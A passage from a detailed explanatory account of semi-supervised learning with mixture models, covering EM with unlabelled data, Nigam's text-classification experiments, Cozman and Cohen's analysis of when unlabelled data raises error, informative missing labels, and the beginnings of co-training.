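In either case the entry of 0.7 depends on about ten labels, so its standard error is roughly 0.14. Additional unlabelled patients would locate the group more precisely but would not make this proportion any more certain. The learner needs fewer labels if each component holds exactly one class and it only has to match components to classes. In *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) put the number needed for K classes on the order of K log K. That is also roughly how many random labels it takes to see every class at least once when all are equally common, or about 29 for ten classes.

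### Components with no labels

If a component has no labelled mass, the EM-I formula becomes 0/0. In EM-II, b = U b / U holds for any b, so the entry keeps its starting value. The likelihood is the same for every value of b.

With bell-shaped components, the labelled mass is never exactly zero, which can be worse. Suppose a component covers a thousand unlabelled patients, and its responsibility for the nearest labelled patient, who is ill, is one in a million. If its responsibilities for the other labelled patients are far smaller still, EM-I sets the component's probability of illness to nearly 100%, based mainly on a patient who almost certainly belongs to another component.

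Gaussier and Goutte demonstrated the danger on measurements of 200 crabs, which form four groups: males and females of a blue and an orange species. They labelled nine randomly chosen crabs by sex, none of which was a blue female. EM-I classified the blue females as female with near certainty when two components were reserved for each sex. It classified them as male, again with near certainty, when three components were reserved for males and one for females. The two models had essentially the same likelihood, so the data could not be used to tell which was right.

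To fix this, they added an "unlabelled" column to the table and treated a missing label as one more class. A component without labels then has nearly all its probability in that column, and the classifier divides this evenly between the real classes. For the blue females, it gave a probability of about 50% for each sex.

A component without labels may also represent a new class. Miller and Browning (2003), in *A mixture model framework for class discovery and outlier detection*, considered data in which some unlabelled examples come from classes that nobody has yet identified. Such data violate the usual assumption about missing labels, because examples from an unknown class are never labelled. Their model treats the absence of a label as an observation, and a component with an unusually high share of unlabelled examples becomes a candidate for a new class.

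Bazell and Miller, in *Class Discovery in Galaxy Classification*, tested this idea by hiding every label from one or two known classes and about 90% of the labels from the rest. They compared the mixture with a neural network that learned from labelled examples only and reported an unknown class whenever it was undecided. On 5,217 galaxies, the two were about equally good at telling known from unknown classes, with average error rates of 27.4% for the mixture and 27.7% for the network. On 54,007 objects from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, the mixture's average was 4.2% and the network's 11.7%. Much of that difference comes from one pair of hidden classes, on which the network was wrong 87% of the time. Without that pair, the averages are 3.6% and 5.4%. The comparison may still understate the mixture's advantage, because Bazell and Miller used the true classes to tune the network's threshold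 but not to choose the mixture's number of components.

### Learning from the batch to be classified

Miller and Uyar used the term "combined learning and use" for training on each new batch before classifying it. Only the unlabelled part of the log-likelihood changes from batch to batch.

Suppose a clinic replaces its equipment and every reading rises by 0.5. The old boundary at 2.17 is now too low, but the new batch still forms two groups, centred on 0.5 and 4.5. If EM refits the components to this batch and keeps the old table, the boundary moves to 2.67 without new labels. This works because the shift changes p(x). If the readings stayed the same but the share of ill patients in the second group rose from 70% to 90%, p(x) would not change, and the unlabelled batch could not be used to detect the difference.

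Miller and Uyar expected the method to be most useful when a batch is large or unlike the existing training set. One application they had in mind was an archive of speech recordings, in which each speaker's segment forms a separate batch. Another was the case where a limited data set must be divided between training and testing. A larger test set measures accuracy more reliably but leaves less data for training, and combined learning recovers part of the loss by using the test inputs without their labels. The classifier adjusts to the test inputs as part of its normal operation, although this would be cheating in ordinary supervised learning. As a result, each input's classification depends on the others in the batch.

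### The 1996 experiments

Miller and Uyar's first test used 5,000 artificial waveforms from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Each waveform had 40 features and belonged to one of three classes. They used half of the examples for training and half for testing, and varied how many of the training examples kept their labels. Every model had 12 components. Each point on their curves is the average of 42 trials, with six random starting points for each of seven choices of labelled examples.

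EM-I had a lower error than a radial basis function network trained by a strong supervised method, and the difference was substantial when labels were few. The network couldn't use the unlabelled examples, but it was also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of unlabelled data. Comparing ordinary EM with combined learning is a better test, because combined learning added the 2,500 test inputs to the unlabelled set and kept the same model and labels. This reduced the error significantly further when labels were few. EM-I and EM-II gave similar results throughout.

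The second test used satellite images with 36 features and six classes, and models with 18 components. EM-I did substantially better than Shahshahani and Landgrebe's method with single-class components. The class table may not account for all of the improvement, because Shahshahani and Landgrebe had also maximised a conditional likelihood instead of the joint one. EM-I's error hardly changed across the whole range of numbers of labelled examples. A few labels were apparently enough to fill in the table, and the remaining errors must have had another cause, such as overlapping classes or components of the wrong shape.

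### Later mixtures of experts

Kwon and colleagues found only a handful of later semi-supervised mixtures of experts, most of them for classification. Their own method is for regression, which predicts a number. It builds on work by oceanographers who estimate chlorophyll concentration from satellite measurements. They sort the plentiful satellite data into groups, then use the few water samples to fit a separate formula in each group. This approach assumes that a measurement's group always determines which formula applies.

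Kwon and colleagues allow exceptions. Their algorithm fits a normal mixture to all the inputs and assigns each labelled example to its most likely group. Within each group, it fits a straight-line formula to the half of the labelled examples that agree best with one another. It then estimates how often each group follows each formula. These proportions have the same role as Miller and Uyar's class table, with formulas in place of classes. The method requires more than half of the examples assigned to each group to follow that group's formula.

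They tested this in simulations with ten groups and 2,000 labelled examples. When 40% of examples followed another group's formula, the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was 0.02, compared with 20.9 for the oceanographers' approach. At 60%, above the theoretical limit, it rose to 8.4, while two methods that used only labelled data stayed below 1.3. The gains in prediction were much smaller. At 40%, the new method's prediction error was 0.4% above the lowest possible, and the oceanographers' was 2% above it. On real measurements of 76,127 stars, the new method was slightly better than the best labelled-only method when there were 400 labels and slightly worse when there were 1,000.

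Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025), in *SemiOccam*, also used Miller and Uyar's original classifier, with better features. They took a large image-recognition network that had learned from unlabelled pictures, reduced its output to 60 features per image, and trained the classifier on these with the EM-I updates. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error was 3.73% with only four labels per class, or 40 in total. It fell to 3.51% when they added pseudo-labels, which are classes that the model itself had assigned to unlabelled images, and ran EM again. An ordinary neural-network output layer trained on the same features had an error of 51% with the 40 labels, and needed 4,000 to reach 3.75%.

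The features account for much of this success. When Yann and colleagues added components, accuracy improved with simpler features but declined with features from the large network, because each class already formed something close to a single bell-shaped group. They used ten components for the ten classes, which leaves little need for components that several classes share. The lowest error they list for an earlier method with 40 labels is 4.80%, but such methods have typically trained their networks from scratch, without a large pretrained network.

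## Sorting documents with EM, 1998 to 2000

Miller and Uyar's data sets had at most 40 features. Text has far more, because every different word is a feature, and a modest collection of documents can contain 60,000 of them. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues applied EM to text in *Learning to Classify Text from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents* (1998), and a longer account by Nigam and colleagues followed in 2000. These papers made the method widely known.

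Few people will label documents for long, which was the practical motive for using unlabelled ones. Ken Lang had built a program that learned which articles a person would like on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. After its user had labelled about 1,000 articles, only about half of the program's most confident recommendations were right.

### The naive Bayes model of text

The classifier that Nigam and colleagues started from, naive Bayes, treats a document as a bag of words and ignores their order. To produce a document, the model picks a class at random and then a length. It draws each word separately from the word probabilities of that class, as if rolling a loaded die with one side for every word in the vocabulary. If N(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, the probability of class c is

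P(c | d) ∝ P(c) × Π over words w of P(w | c)^N(w, d)

The model rests on four assumptions:

- The documents come from a mixture model.
- Each class has exactly one component.
- Within a class, words occur independently of one another and of their position.
- A document's length does not depend on its class.

All four are false for real text. For example, a single article may cover several topics, and both grammar and subject matter make some words likely to occur together.

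Naive Bayes still often classifies well, because it only has to give the right class the highest probability, even if that probability is wrong. Its probabilities are usually far too close to 0 or 1, because it counts overlapping evidence repeatedly over a whole document. If "ice" and "puck" nearly always occur together, the second word adds little evidence, but the model counts both in full.

### How "lecture" becomes evidence

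Suppose a learner has to recognise web pages about university courses, and its few labelled examples show that these pages often contain the word "homework". Many unlabelled pages that contain "homework" also contain "lecture". If the learner treats these as probable course pages, "lecture" becomes evidence that a page is about a course, even if the word occurs in no labelled page.

EM applies this reasoning to all words at once. Let r_c(d) be the responsibility of class c for document d. For a labelled document, it is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

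1. Estimate the class and word probabilities from the labelled documents alone.
2. E-step: use these probabilities to compute r_c(d) for every unlabelled document.
3. M-step: estimate the probabilities again from all the documents, dividing each unlabelled one among the classes according to its responsibilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving, which usually took about ten rounds.

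With V words in the vocabulary, K classes and D documents, the formulas for steps 1 and 3 are

P(w | c) = [1 + Σ over d of N(w, d) r_c(d)] / [V + Σ over d of (length of d) r_c(d)]

P(c) = [1 + Σ over d of r_c(d)] / [K + D]

In step 1 the sums cover only the labelled documents, and D is their number. The 1 added to each numerator smooths the estimates. Without it, a word missing from the labelled course pages would have probability zero in that class, and a single occurrence in a document would rule the class out. This smoothing is equivalent to a prior that favours even probabilities, so EM here increases the likelihood multiplied by that prior.

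Take a vocabulary of four words. One labelled course page contains only "homework", and one labelled page of another kind contains only "recipe". Ten unlabelled pages contain "homework" and "lecture", and ten contain "recipe" and "oven". From the labelled pages alone, "homework" has a probability of 2/5 in course pages and 1/5 in others, while "lecture" has 1/5 in both. Each unlabelled page with "homework" therefore has a 2/3 probability of being a course page, and each one with "recipe" has 1/3. The M-step then gives

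P(lecture | course) = (1 + 10 × 2/3) / (4 + 21) = 0.307

P(lecture | other) = (1 + 10 × 1/3) / (4 + 21) = 0.173

A new page containing only "lecture" started with a 50% probability of being a course page. This rose to 64% after one round of EM and to 91% when EM converged.

Nigam and colleagues ran EM with one labelled page for each of four classes and 2,500 unlabelled pages. The one labelled page for the course class described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth College, so the words most typical of that class at first included "artificial", "intelligence" and "dartmouth". After two rounds of EM, they included "lecture", "homework", "due" and "assignment". Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% by the time EM converged.

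### Twenty newsgroups

The main test used 20,017 articles from 20 Usenet groups, and the task was to name the group each article had appeared in. Several groups are easy to confuse, because five deal with computers and three with religion. Nigam and colleagues removed the headers, including the subject lines, along with very common words and words that occurred only once. This left 62,258 different words.

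They held out the latest 20% of articles in each group for testing, because articles posted close together often quote one another and a real classifier has to sort future articles. They drew 10,000 unlabelled articles at random from the rest and took the labelled sets from the remaining 6,000. The results for small labelled sets are averages over up to ten different sets.

| Labelled articles | Naive Bayes, labelled only | EM with 10,000 unlabelled |
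|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 35% |
| 40 | 27% | 43% |
| 300 | 52% | 66% |
| 5,500 | 76% | 78% |

With 300 labelled articles, adding the unlabelled ones cut the error by about 30%. EM reached 70% accuracy with 600 labels, compared with 2,000 for naive Bayes alone. However, adding only a small number of unlabelled articles to a small labelled set lowered accuracy. Nigam and colleagues suspected that naive Bayes was overconfident, assigning each unlabelled article almost entirely to one class, often the wrong one, and that these mistakes even out only over a large number of articles.

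The labels mattered mainly as a starting point. *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification* (Nigam, 2001), a thesis, describes this work as the first use of the approach for classifying text. In it, Nigam removed the labelled articles once they had supplied the initial estimates. With 40 labelled articles, accuracy was 43% whether they were kept or removed. Using the test labels to rename components that had drifted to the wrong class raised accuracy only from 43% to 45%.

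Unlabelled text is still useful when labels are scarce. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) reports gains of 4–5% in judging the safety of prompts with 200 labelled examples, though on one data set the benefit disappeared with more labels. A large language model can now also supply the first labels. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (Rahman and Caragea, 2025), such a model labels the unlabelled texts, and two smaller networks train on the results.

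### Where unlabelled documents lowered accuracy

Nigam and colleagues next tested EM on WebKB, a collection of web pages from university computer science departments. They used 4,199 student, faculty, course and project pages, with each type as a class. They tested on one university at a time and trained on pages from elsewhere, with 2,500 unlabelled pages. With four labelled pages, EM raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. With 240, it lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%, and the loss was statistically significant for two of the four universities.

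Naive Bayes could already make reasonable estimates from 240 labelled pages, but unlabelled pages made up 91% of the data that EM fitted. EM was therefore close to unsupervised clustering, and the clusters that best fitted the model did not quite match the four classes.

On Reuters news articles, EM lowered accuracy even with few labels. A separate classifier picked out articles on each of the ten most common topics. Each classifier learned from ten labelled articles on its topic, 40 on other topics and 7,000 unlabelled ones. Accuracy fell with EM for seven of the ten topics, and for company acquisitions it dropped from 86.9% to 81.3%.

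Since a classifier can score well here by answering "no" every time, Nigam and colleagues preferred another measure, the breakeven point. Precision is the share of the selected articles that are on the topic, and recall is the share of articles on the topic that the classifier selects. The breakeven point is the value they share when the selection threshold is set to make them equal. EM did worse than naive Bayes on six topics by this measure, with the largest drop on shipping, from 44.3% to 34.1%.

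The assumption of one component per class was badly wrong here. Articles outside a given topic covered up to 89 other topics, but the model used a single set of word probabilities for all of them.

### A weight on the unlabelled documents

One remedy is to multiply the unlabelled part of the log-likelihood by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

Σ over labelled documents of log [P(c) P(d | c)] + λ × Σ over unlabelled documents of log [Σ over c of P(c) P(d | c)]

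The E-step stays the same. In the M-step, every count from an unlabelled document shrinks by the factor λ. If λ_d is λ for an unlabelled document and 1 for a labelled one, the word probabilities become

P(w | c) = [1 + Σ over d of λ_d N(w, d) r_c(d)] / [V + Σ over d of λ_d (length of d) r_c(d)]

The class probabilities change in the same way, with λ_d r_c(d) in the numerator and K plus the sum of all the λ_d in the denominator. Setting λ to 0 gives naive Bayes, and 1 gives plain EM. The weight limits the effect of the false assumptions without correcting them, and it also limits the influence of any poisoned documents in the unlabelled set.

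Nigam and colleagues chose λ by leave-one-out testing. For each candidate value, they classified every labelled document as if it were new, then kept the value that gave the most correct classifications. Rerunning EM for each document would have been slow, so they ran it once on all the data and subtracted each document's word counts before classifying it.

On WebKB with 240 labels, this procedure gave the unlabelled pages 5% of the total weight, so each one counted for about a two-hundredth of a labelled page. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for plain EM and 81% for naive Bayes. The one-point gain over naive Bayes was not statistically significant, so reducing the weight of the unlabelled pages stopped them from lowering accuracy but did not clearly improve it.

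Intermediate values of the weight λ were more useful with fewer labels. With 80 labelled documents, an intermediate value was significantly better than either extreme, but only if the best value was known. It is hard to choose λ well from a few labelled documents. When labels were very scarce, choosing it by leave-one-out testing did about as well as plain EM and missed the further gain that the best value would have brought.

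### Several components for each class

The other remedy is to model a class with several components, each with its own word probabilities. A class of sports articles may include hockey, where "ice" and "puck" occur together, and baseball, where "bat" and "base" do. A separate component for each sport can represent these links, which a single set of word probabilities cannot.

Each component belongs to a single class, as in Shahshahani and Landgrebe's model, so the probability that a document belongs to a class is the sum of the responsibilities of that class's components. For a labelled document, the E-step sets the responsibilities of other classes' components to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Nigam and colleagues started EM by spreading the labelled documents of each class at random over its components.

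For Reuters, they kept one component for the topic and tried between one and 40 for everything else. These are the breakeven points, averaged over the ten topics:

| Model | Training data | Average breakeven |
|---|---|---|
| One component per class | Labelled only | 58.8% |
| One component per class | Labelled and unlabelled | 56.0% |
| Several, best number in hindsight | Labelled only | 63.9% |
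| Several, best number in hindsight | Labelled and unlabelled | 66.5% |
| Several, number chosen by leave-one-out testing | Labelled and unlabelled | 59.1% |

With the best number of components, EM beat ordinary naive Bayes on nine of the ten topics. On the acquisitions topic, the breakeven point rose from 69.4% to 83.9%. But about two-thirds of the average gain came from the extra components, which also helped without unlabelled articles.

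The best number of components was also known only from the test results. When Nigam and colleagues chose it by leave-one-out testing on the 50 labelled articles, most of the gain disappeared, and EM was better than naive Bayes on five topics and worse on the other five. This procedure usually chose too few components. They blamed their shortcut of subtracting the held-out article's word counts from the fitted model, because the article still influences the model afterwards. Using too many components can be even worse. On shipping, the breakeven point fell from 42.3% with five components for the other topics to 5.4% with 40.

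### When higher likelihood means higher accuracy

EM raises the model's likelihood, but the user wants accuracy. In a later book chapter, *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell argue that a model need not be realistic as long as likelihood and accuracy rise together. They measured this correlation by comparing the probability of each fitted model with its accuracy on the test set.

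On the 20 newsgroups, the correlation between a model's probability and its accuracy was 0.98. For acquisitions in the Reuters data, with one component for all other topics, it was −0.99, so more probable models were less accurate. The most probable solution put most of the other articles in one component, but the acquisitions component also contained many of them. With ten components for the other topics, the correlation was +0.55, and the acquisitions component contained nearly all the relevant articles and few others.

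These correlations explain the results well, but computing them requires the test set's labels. Someone with 50 labelled articles therefore can't use them to decide whether to train on the unlabelled ones.

Nigam's thesis contains a similar case with 70 subfields of computer science as the classes. Keyword matching gave rough labels to 12,657 research papers. Naive Bayes trained on these was 63% accurate, and running EM with 17,625 further papers lowered this to 58%. When the model pooled word counts across related subfields, EM reached 66%. The test set had only 400 papers, so the gain over naive Bayes is about 12 papers.

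Where likelihood and accuracy do agree, a better search for the maximum should help. The book chapter tests deterministic annealing, which replaces the responsibilities in the E-step with

r_c(d) ∝ [P(c) P(d | c)]^β

When β is near 0, EM shares every document almost equally among the classes, and the function it maximises has a single peak. Raising β slowly to 1 restores the original function, while EM follows the peak as it moves.

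On the five computer groups with ten labels, annealing found more probable models than plain EM, but its accuracy was 51%, against 58% for plain EM. The labels have almost no influence while β is small, so components often settled on the wrong class. If every component had been matched to the right class, accuracy would have been 67%. Nigam and colleagues suggest that a person could match them by reading each component's ten most typical words, which for one component began with "jpeg", "image" and "graphics".

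## When unlabelled data raises the error, 2002 to 2004

In 1978 Terence O'Neill wrote that "unclassified observations should certainly not be discarded", and theoretical work over the next two decades supported him. In experiments, however, unlabelled data sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did with Nigam's web pages and news articles. Shahshahani and Landgrebe had encountered the problem in 1994 and blamed outliers and examples of unknown classes. They advised using unlabelled data only when the labelled data alone gave a poor classifier.

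Between 2002 and 2004, Fabio Cozman, Ira Cohen and their colleagues worked out an explanation of why unlabelled data can raise a classifier's error. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) traced the increase to bias, the error that remains in an estimate however much data the learner has. *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cozman and Cohen, 2006) set out the argument at greater length.

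### What the estimate tends to

Suppose that each example keeps its label with probability s, regardless of its features and class. Let p_φ be the model with parameters φ. In the log-likelihood, a labelled example contributes log p_φ(x, y) and an unlabelled one log p_φ(x). Divide the total by the number of examples, and it becomes an average. As the data grow, this average tends to its expected value:

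s E[log p_φ(x, y)] + (1 − s) E[log p_φ(x)]

Here E is an average over the true distribution of inputs and classes. The theorem is that, under mild technical conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate tends to the φ that maximises this expression.

Because log p_φ(x, y) is the sum of log p_φ(x) and log p_φ(y|x), the expression is equal to

E[log p_φ(x)] + s E[log p_φ(y|x)]

A classifier needs p(y|x), and only the second term measures how well the model fits it. Each added unlabelled example reduces s and therefore the weight of that term.

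If the model is right, this does no harm. By Jensen's inequality, both terms are highest at the true parameters, so the estimate converges to them for any s above zero. Unlabelled examples then only reduce the variance, which is how much the estimate changes from one sample to another.

If the model is wrong, the two terms can peak at different parameter values. With labelled data alone, the estimate approaches one limit. As unlabelled examples come to outnumber the labelled ones, it moves towards another, where p_φ(x) fits best and the labels are used for little more than naming the classes. If the classifier at this second limit has a higher error than the learner's current one, adding enough unlabelled data must raise the error.

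### A false model that fits the inputs exactly

Cozman and Cohen illustrate this with an invented problem, predicting a baby's sex from two facts about the mother. Half of the babies are boys. The mother craves chocolate in 90% of pregnancies with a boy and 20% of those with a girl. Her weight gain depends only on the craving, and is low for 20% of mothers with the craving and 70% of those without it. The best rule is to ignore weight gain and predict a boy if there is a craving, which is wrong 15% of the time.

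Now suppose the learner uses naive Bayes, which wrongly treats craving and weight gain as independent once the sex is known. The learner is given how common the craving is for each sex and has to estimate the rest. From many labelled examples, it correctly estimates that weight gain is low in 60% of pregnancies with a girl and 25% of those with a boy. Although the model is false, its predictions follow the best rule and have an error of 15%.

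From unlabelled examples, the learner sees only how often each combination of craving and weight gain occurs. Low gain occurs without a craving in 31.5% of pregnancies and with one in 11%. If g and b are the shares of low gain for girls and boys, naive Bayes requires

0.4g + 0.05b = 0.315

0.1g + 0.45b = 0.11

The solution is g = 0.78 and b = 0.07. The learner attributes the direct link between craving and weight to the baby's sex, so it exaggerates how much weight gain differs between the sexes. It now predicts a girl for any mother with low weight gain, even one who craves chocolate, and the error rises to 22%.

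These values reproduce the frequency of all four combinations exactly, so checking the model against unlabelled data, however extensive, would reveal no error. Only labels could show that the true share for girls is 60% rather than 78%.

### Two bell-shaped classes

A second example uses normal distributions. Class A makes up 60% of the data and has its centre at (0, 1.5). Class B makes up the other 40% and has its centre at (1.5, 0). Both features have variance 1 in each class. They are independent in class A but have a correlation of 0.8 in class B, which naive Bayes ignores. The learner knows the centres and variances and estimates only w, the weight of class A. Its boundary is then the line

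x₂ = x₁ + (2/3) log[(1 − w)/w]

and it assigns points above the line to class A.

| | w | Boundary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line of this form | 0.665 | x₂ = x₁ − 0.458 | 6.98% |
| Limit with labelled data | 0.600 | x₂ = x₁ − 0.270 | 7.36% |
| Limit with unlabelled data | 0.545 | x₂ = x₁ − 0.120 | 8.14% |

The labelled data give the correct weight, but the best line needs a higher one to compensate for the correlation missing from the model. The unlabelled data instead lower the estimate. EM settles where w equals the average responsibility of class A over all the examples. Among the points of class B, the correlation keeps the difference x₂ − x₁ close to its average, so fewer of them stray towards class A than the model predicts. Class A's average responsibility is therefore lower than it would be under the right model, and w falls. Most of the increase in error occurs well before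 the labels become negligible. With one example in ten labelled, the error in the limit is already about 8.0%.

Unlabelled data can also correct the boundary. If the correlation in class B is −0.8, the data move the boundary towards the best line, although the error falls only from 16.66% to 16.61%. If the correlation is −0.2, the best line lies between the two limits, and the learner reaches it when about 8% of the examples are labelled.

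### The case against EM

Several researchers suspected that EM was at fault, because it can stop at a poor local maximum or run into numerical trouble. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo report this suspicion in a draft of their paper, *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*. They agree that these failures happen, but the theorem is about the exact maximum of the likelihood, however the learner finds it. In the example with two normal classes, the function to be maximised has a single peak, so EM has no poor local maximum to stop at. The example of the mothers needs only two linear equations.

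Other researchers found the result unsurprising, since they held that anything can happen when the model is wrong. Cozman and colleagues replied that every classifier models reality inexactly, yet more labelled data almost always help. In the example with two normal classes, the model is equally wrong whichever kind of data is added, but more labels bring the error down towards 7.36% while more unlabelled data raise it to 8.14%.

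### Few labels and many features

These limits are for unlimited data, but with few labels, variance can matter more than bias. If the learner in the last example has ten labelled points, its estimate of w varies so much that the average error is about 9.6%, and unlimited unlabelled data would reduce this to 8.1%. With 100 labelled points, the average error is about 7.5%, and the same unlabelled data would raise it to 8.1%.

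Cozman and Cohen found this pattern in Adult, a public collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adding unlabelled records improved a naive Bayes classifier when 30 records were labelled, but made it worse as the number of labelled records grew towards 3,000.

The number of features also matters, because each one adds parameters to estimate and therefore variance. In a simulation with 49 features, where naive Bayes ignored links between pairs of features, unlabelled data reduced its error when labels were few and increased it when there were more. Cozman and colleagues suggest that Nigam's newsgroup experiments succeeded because, with tens of thousands of words and a few hundred labels, the reduction in variance outweighed any added bias, even though the model was false. Nigam and colleagues had thought that more features could make unlabelled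 data more harmful. Cozman and colleagues expected the opposite, and Shahshahani and Landgrebe's experiments supported that expectation.

Cozman and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on 100 labelled examples from Shuttle, a set of readings from NASA's space shuttle with only nine features. The classifier became less accurate when they added 43,400 unlabelled examples. They also varied the relative weight of the two kinds of data, as Nigam had. The error rose steadily as the weight shifted from the labelled to the unlabelled examples, so no weighting did better than using the labelled examples alone.

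### Looking for a better model

If a false model causes the harm, a better one should remove it. Tree-augmented naive Bayes lets each feature depend on one other feature as well as on the class. On the Shuttle dataset, with 100 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled examples, it had a much lower error than naive Bayes. Searching over many possible sets of dependencies lowered the error further. Cohen, Cozman and colleagues (2004) applied such a search to recognising facial expressions and detecting faces.

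The search fits each candidate model to all the data, then estimates its accuracy from the labelled examples. This worked well with a moderate number of labels but poorly with very few, because the accuracy estimates were unreliable.

Cozman and Cohen recommend first training a classifier on the labelled data alone. If adding unlabelled data makes it significantly less accurate, that is evidence that the model is incorrect, and the user should revise the model or discard the unlabelled data. They also recommend considering labelling some of the unlabelled examples, since a few hundred well-chosen labels may help more than thousands of unlabelled inputs.

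The problem persisted after this advice, and Fox-Roberts and Rosten (2014), in *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning*, still reported that unlabelled data often gave disappointing results in practice. For regression, *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) shows that unlabelled data can improve a straightforward estimator only if the learner can estimate the average outcome for each input well enough. Otherwise the unlabelled data can make the estimate less precise. The paper proposes another estimator that is guaranteed to be at least as efficient as one using labelled data alone.

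### Different sources and unknown classes

Cozman and colleagues set aside two further errors. Labelled and unlabelled examples may come from different distributions, which they considered a serious danger, and some classes may occur only among the unlabelled examples. If a hospital has labelled scans of two diseases and the unlabelled scans include a third, a model with one component for each known disease has to fit the third with those two components, which can shift them away from the diseases they are supposed to represent. Miller and Browning's mixture for class discovery was meant to address this second problem. Both errors can arise by accident, but an adversary who supplies unlabelled examples can also cause them on purpose.

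A common form of the first error is that the classes occur at different rates in the labelled set than in the whole population. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and it labels half of the ill patients but only 5% of the healthy ones. The labelled set then contains 50 ill and 45 healthy patients, which suggests that more than half of all patients are ill. If the hospital knows these labelling rates, it can recover the true totals of 100 and 900 by counting each labelled ill patient twice and each labelled healthy patient 20 times.

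In practice the rates are usually unknown. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (2023) gives two ways to estimate them and a rough test of whether labels are missing more often for some classes. Any semi-supervised method can then use weights computed from the estimated rates. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) combines such weights with guessed labels for the unlabelled examples, so that the result is unbiased if either the weights or the guesses are. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) uses the same principle to estimate how common each class is in the unlabelled set.

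### Labels missing for a reason

Statisticians distinguish three ways that labels can be missing. Labels are missing completely at random if the chance of a missing label depends on neither the features nor the class. They are missing at random if it depends only on the features, and missing not at random if it also depends on the class, as when a hospital labels more of its ill patients.

Even the second case can mislead a learner. If a hospital labels only adults' scans, the labels give no direct evidence about children. *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (2018) shows that methods that assume labels are missing completely at random can become severely overconfident about regions with only unlabelled examples. One such method is self-training, in which a classifier trains on its own predictions.

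But the pattern of missing labels can also be useful. In the earlier example, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the class changes at 3.7. If an expert labels everything except the doubtful inputs, those within 0.5 of the boundary, then all the unlabelled inputs lie between 3.2 and 4.2, and the boundary is the middle of that interval. The expert's choice of which inputs to label therefore contains information about where the class changes, although the inputs themselves still contain none.

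Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *An Apparent Paradox*, developed this idea for two normal classes with the same spread. Their model has an additional part for the probability q(x) that an input lacks a label:

log [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] = ξ₀ + ξ₁ d(x)²

Here d(x) is the log of the ratio of the two class probabilities, so it is zero on the boundary. If ξ₁ is negative, labels are missing most often near the boundary. The learner adds log q(x) to the log-likelihood for each unlabelled example and log [1 − q(x)] for each labelled one, then fits the classifier and the ξ parameters together.

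To measure the effect, they used Fisher information, which indicates how precisely data determine a parameter. If γ is the expected share of missing labels, the information about the boundary is

information in a fully labelled sample − γ × (information lost with the labels) + information in the pattern of missing labels

The third term can be larger than the second, in which case a classifier trained on partly labelled data may have a lower expected error than one trained on the same data fully labelled. Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, report that the gain is largest when the classes overlap moderately, labels are few, and whether a label is missing depends strongly on how uncertain the case's class is.

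Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification*, explain this apparent paradox. The fully labelled sample doesn't record which cases the expert would have skipped. If it did, it would always contain at least as much information as the partly labelled one. A hospital with complete diagnoses could therefore still benefit from recording which ones its doctors found difficult.

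Some evidence suggests that labels go missing in this way. Ahfock and McLachlan examined measurements of cells that experts had sorted by hand, and most of the cells the experts left unsorted seemed to lie near class boundaries. In *Semi-supervised Gaussian mixture modelling with a missing-data mechanism in R*, Lyu, Ahfock and colleagues (2023) used 76 colonoscopy videos that seven doctors had judged. They kept the true label only where all seven agreed, and the remaining cases tended to lie where the classes overlapped. This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers removed those labels themselves.

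Later papers extend the analysis beyond normal distributions. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (2026) covers exponential distributions. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (Wu and Wang, 2026) covers Weibull distributions, which are often used to model lifetimes, and includes an example using partly simulated data on hard-drive failures.

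All these gains depend on assuming the right reason for the missing labels. Suppose the expert in the earlier example also skips every input between 4.2 and 5.2 because a faulty machine produced them. The unlabelled interval now runs from 3.2 to 5.2. A learner that assumes the expert skipped all these inputs out of doubt will put the boundary at 4.2 instead of 3.7, and every label will be consistent with that boundary.

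## Views, margins, graphs and the limits of assumptions, 1998 to 2019

A mixture model describes how the inputs of every class are distributed, which is more than classification requires, and if the model is wrong, unlabelled data can make the classifier worse. From the late 1990s, researchers tried weaker assumptions that concern only the link between inputs and classes. Some assumed that two descriptions of the same input should lead to the same class. Others assumed that class boundaries avoid regions dense with inputs, or that similar inputs share a class.

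### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, started from the observation that a web page has two descriptions, or views. One view, x₁, is the text of the page. The other, x₂, is the text of the links that point to it. Co-training uses the views as follows:

1. Train one classifier on each view, using the few labelled pages.
2. Let each classifier label the unlabelled pages it is most confident about.
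3. Add those pages to the other classifier's training set, and repeat.

If a link to a page reads "my advisor", for example, the link classifier can label the page as a faculty member's home page. The text classifier then learns which words occur on such pages.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that each view is sufficient, so there are rules f₁ and f₂ with f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = y for every example that can occur. The second is that the views are independent once the class is known:

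P(x₁, x₂ | y) = P(x₁ | y) P(x₂ | y)

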